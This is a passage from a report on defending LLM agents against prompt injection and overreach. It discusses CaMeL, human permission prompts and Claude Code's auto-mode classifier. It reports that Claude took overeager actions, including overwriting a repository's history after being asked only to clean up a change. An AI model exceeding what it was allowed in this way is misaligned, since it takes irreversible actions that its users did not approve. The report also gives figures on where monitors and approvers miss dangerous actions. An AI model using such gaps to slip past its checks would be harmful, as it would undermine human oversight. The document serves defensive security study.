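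Allowed channels can also leak confidential information. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if an agent may send email, a plausible message can still contain confidential data. It adds that features CaMeL's interpreter inherits from Python make it hard to prove strong guarantees about where information goes, and recommends a language designed for security.

False content can also do harm without any forbidden action, as in the invoice email that Barracuda described. If the clerk believes a false summary and updates the supplier register, every later payment to the thief will pass the check.

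### Human approval as a probabilistic layer

CaMeL can ask the user when a policy doesn't allow an action, Safe Url can show a warning, and the Rule of Two can require supervision. Software can guarantee that a person is asked, but the person's decision is no more certain to be right than a filter's.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier account by Anthropic. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But testers in an experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which suggests that many people approve without reading.

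People seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected some plans for being poor rather than dangerous. Still, a clerk would probably review one monthly list of payees and amounts more carefully than fifty separate approval requests.

Many users turn off some or all of the permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

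Auto mode, the classifier that replaces these prompts, also misses dangerous actions:

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions by Claude | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands also shown to testers | 11% |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to overreach, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. In one example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the repository's history. Anthropic hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

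Vague requests may make this much worse. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, in which 81% of risky actions got through. Some risky actions never reached the classifier, and it missed 70% of those that did. The exact rates may be unreliable because this is a second-hand account and a Claude model did much of the grading.

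Combining a person with a classifier may help less than expected. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only six of them (5%). Adding the testers' decisions would have reduced the share missed from 11.0% to 10.4%. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands the classifier missed apparently also looked harmless to people.

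### Whether better models will need fewer limits

The main objection to tight limits is that they remove what makes agents useful. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Many people want an agent because it can handle tasks nobody planned for.

Limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push users towards less secure alternatives.

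Supporters of looser limits also expect models to improve. OpenAI believes that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person, although it adds that using one won't always be feasible or affordable. There is some evidence for this trend. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents on 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models with no added safeguards, compared with 5.83% against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's automatic reviewer on. No attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models with auto mode on.

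However, Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against an older Claude model, and nobody adapted them to the newer ones. By the rule of three, the result from 72 scenarios is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 4% of scenarios for auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He also draws the opposite conclusion from the progress of AI models, and wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm because models have become so good at finding ways through firewalls.

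The disagreement is easier to settle for a particular rule than for agents in general. Suppose three genuine suppliers change banks each month, and confirming each change by phone costs the company $20. The approved list then costs $60 a month. If the company also receives one fraudulent $10,000 invoice each month, the list saves money as long as the model would otherwise pay more than 0.6% of such invoices. For a research agent that visits thousands of unfamiliar websites, a list of approved sites would block most of its work, so a more resistant model is worth much more there.
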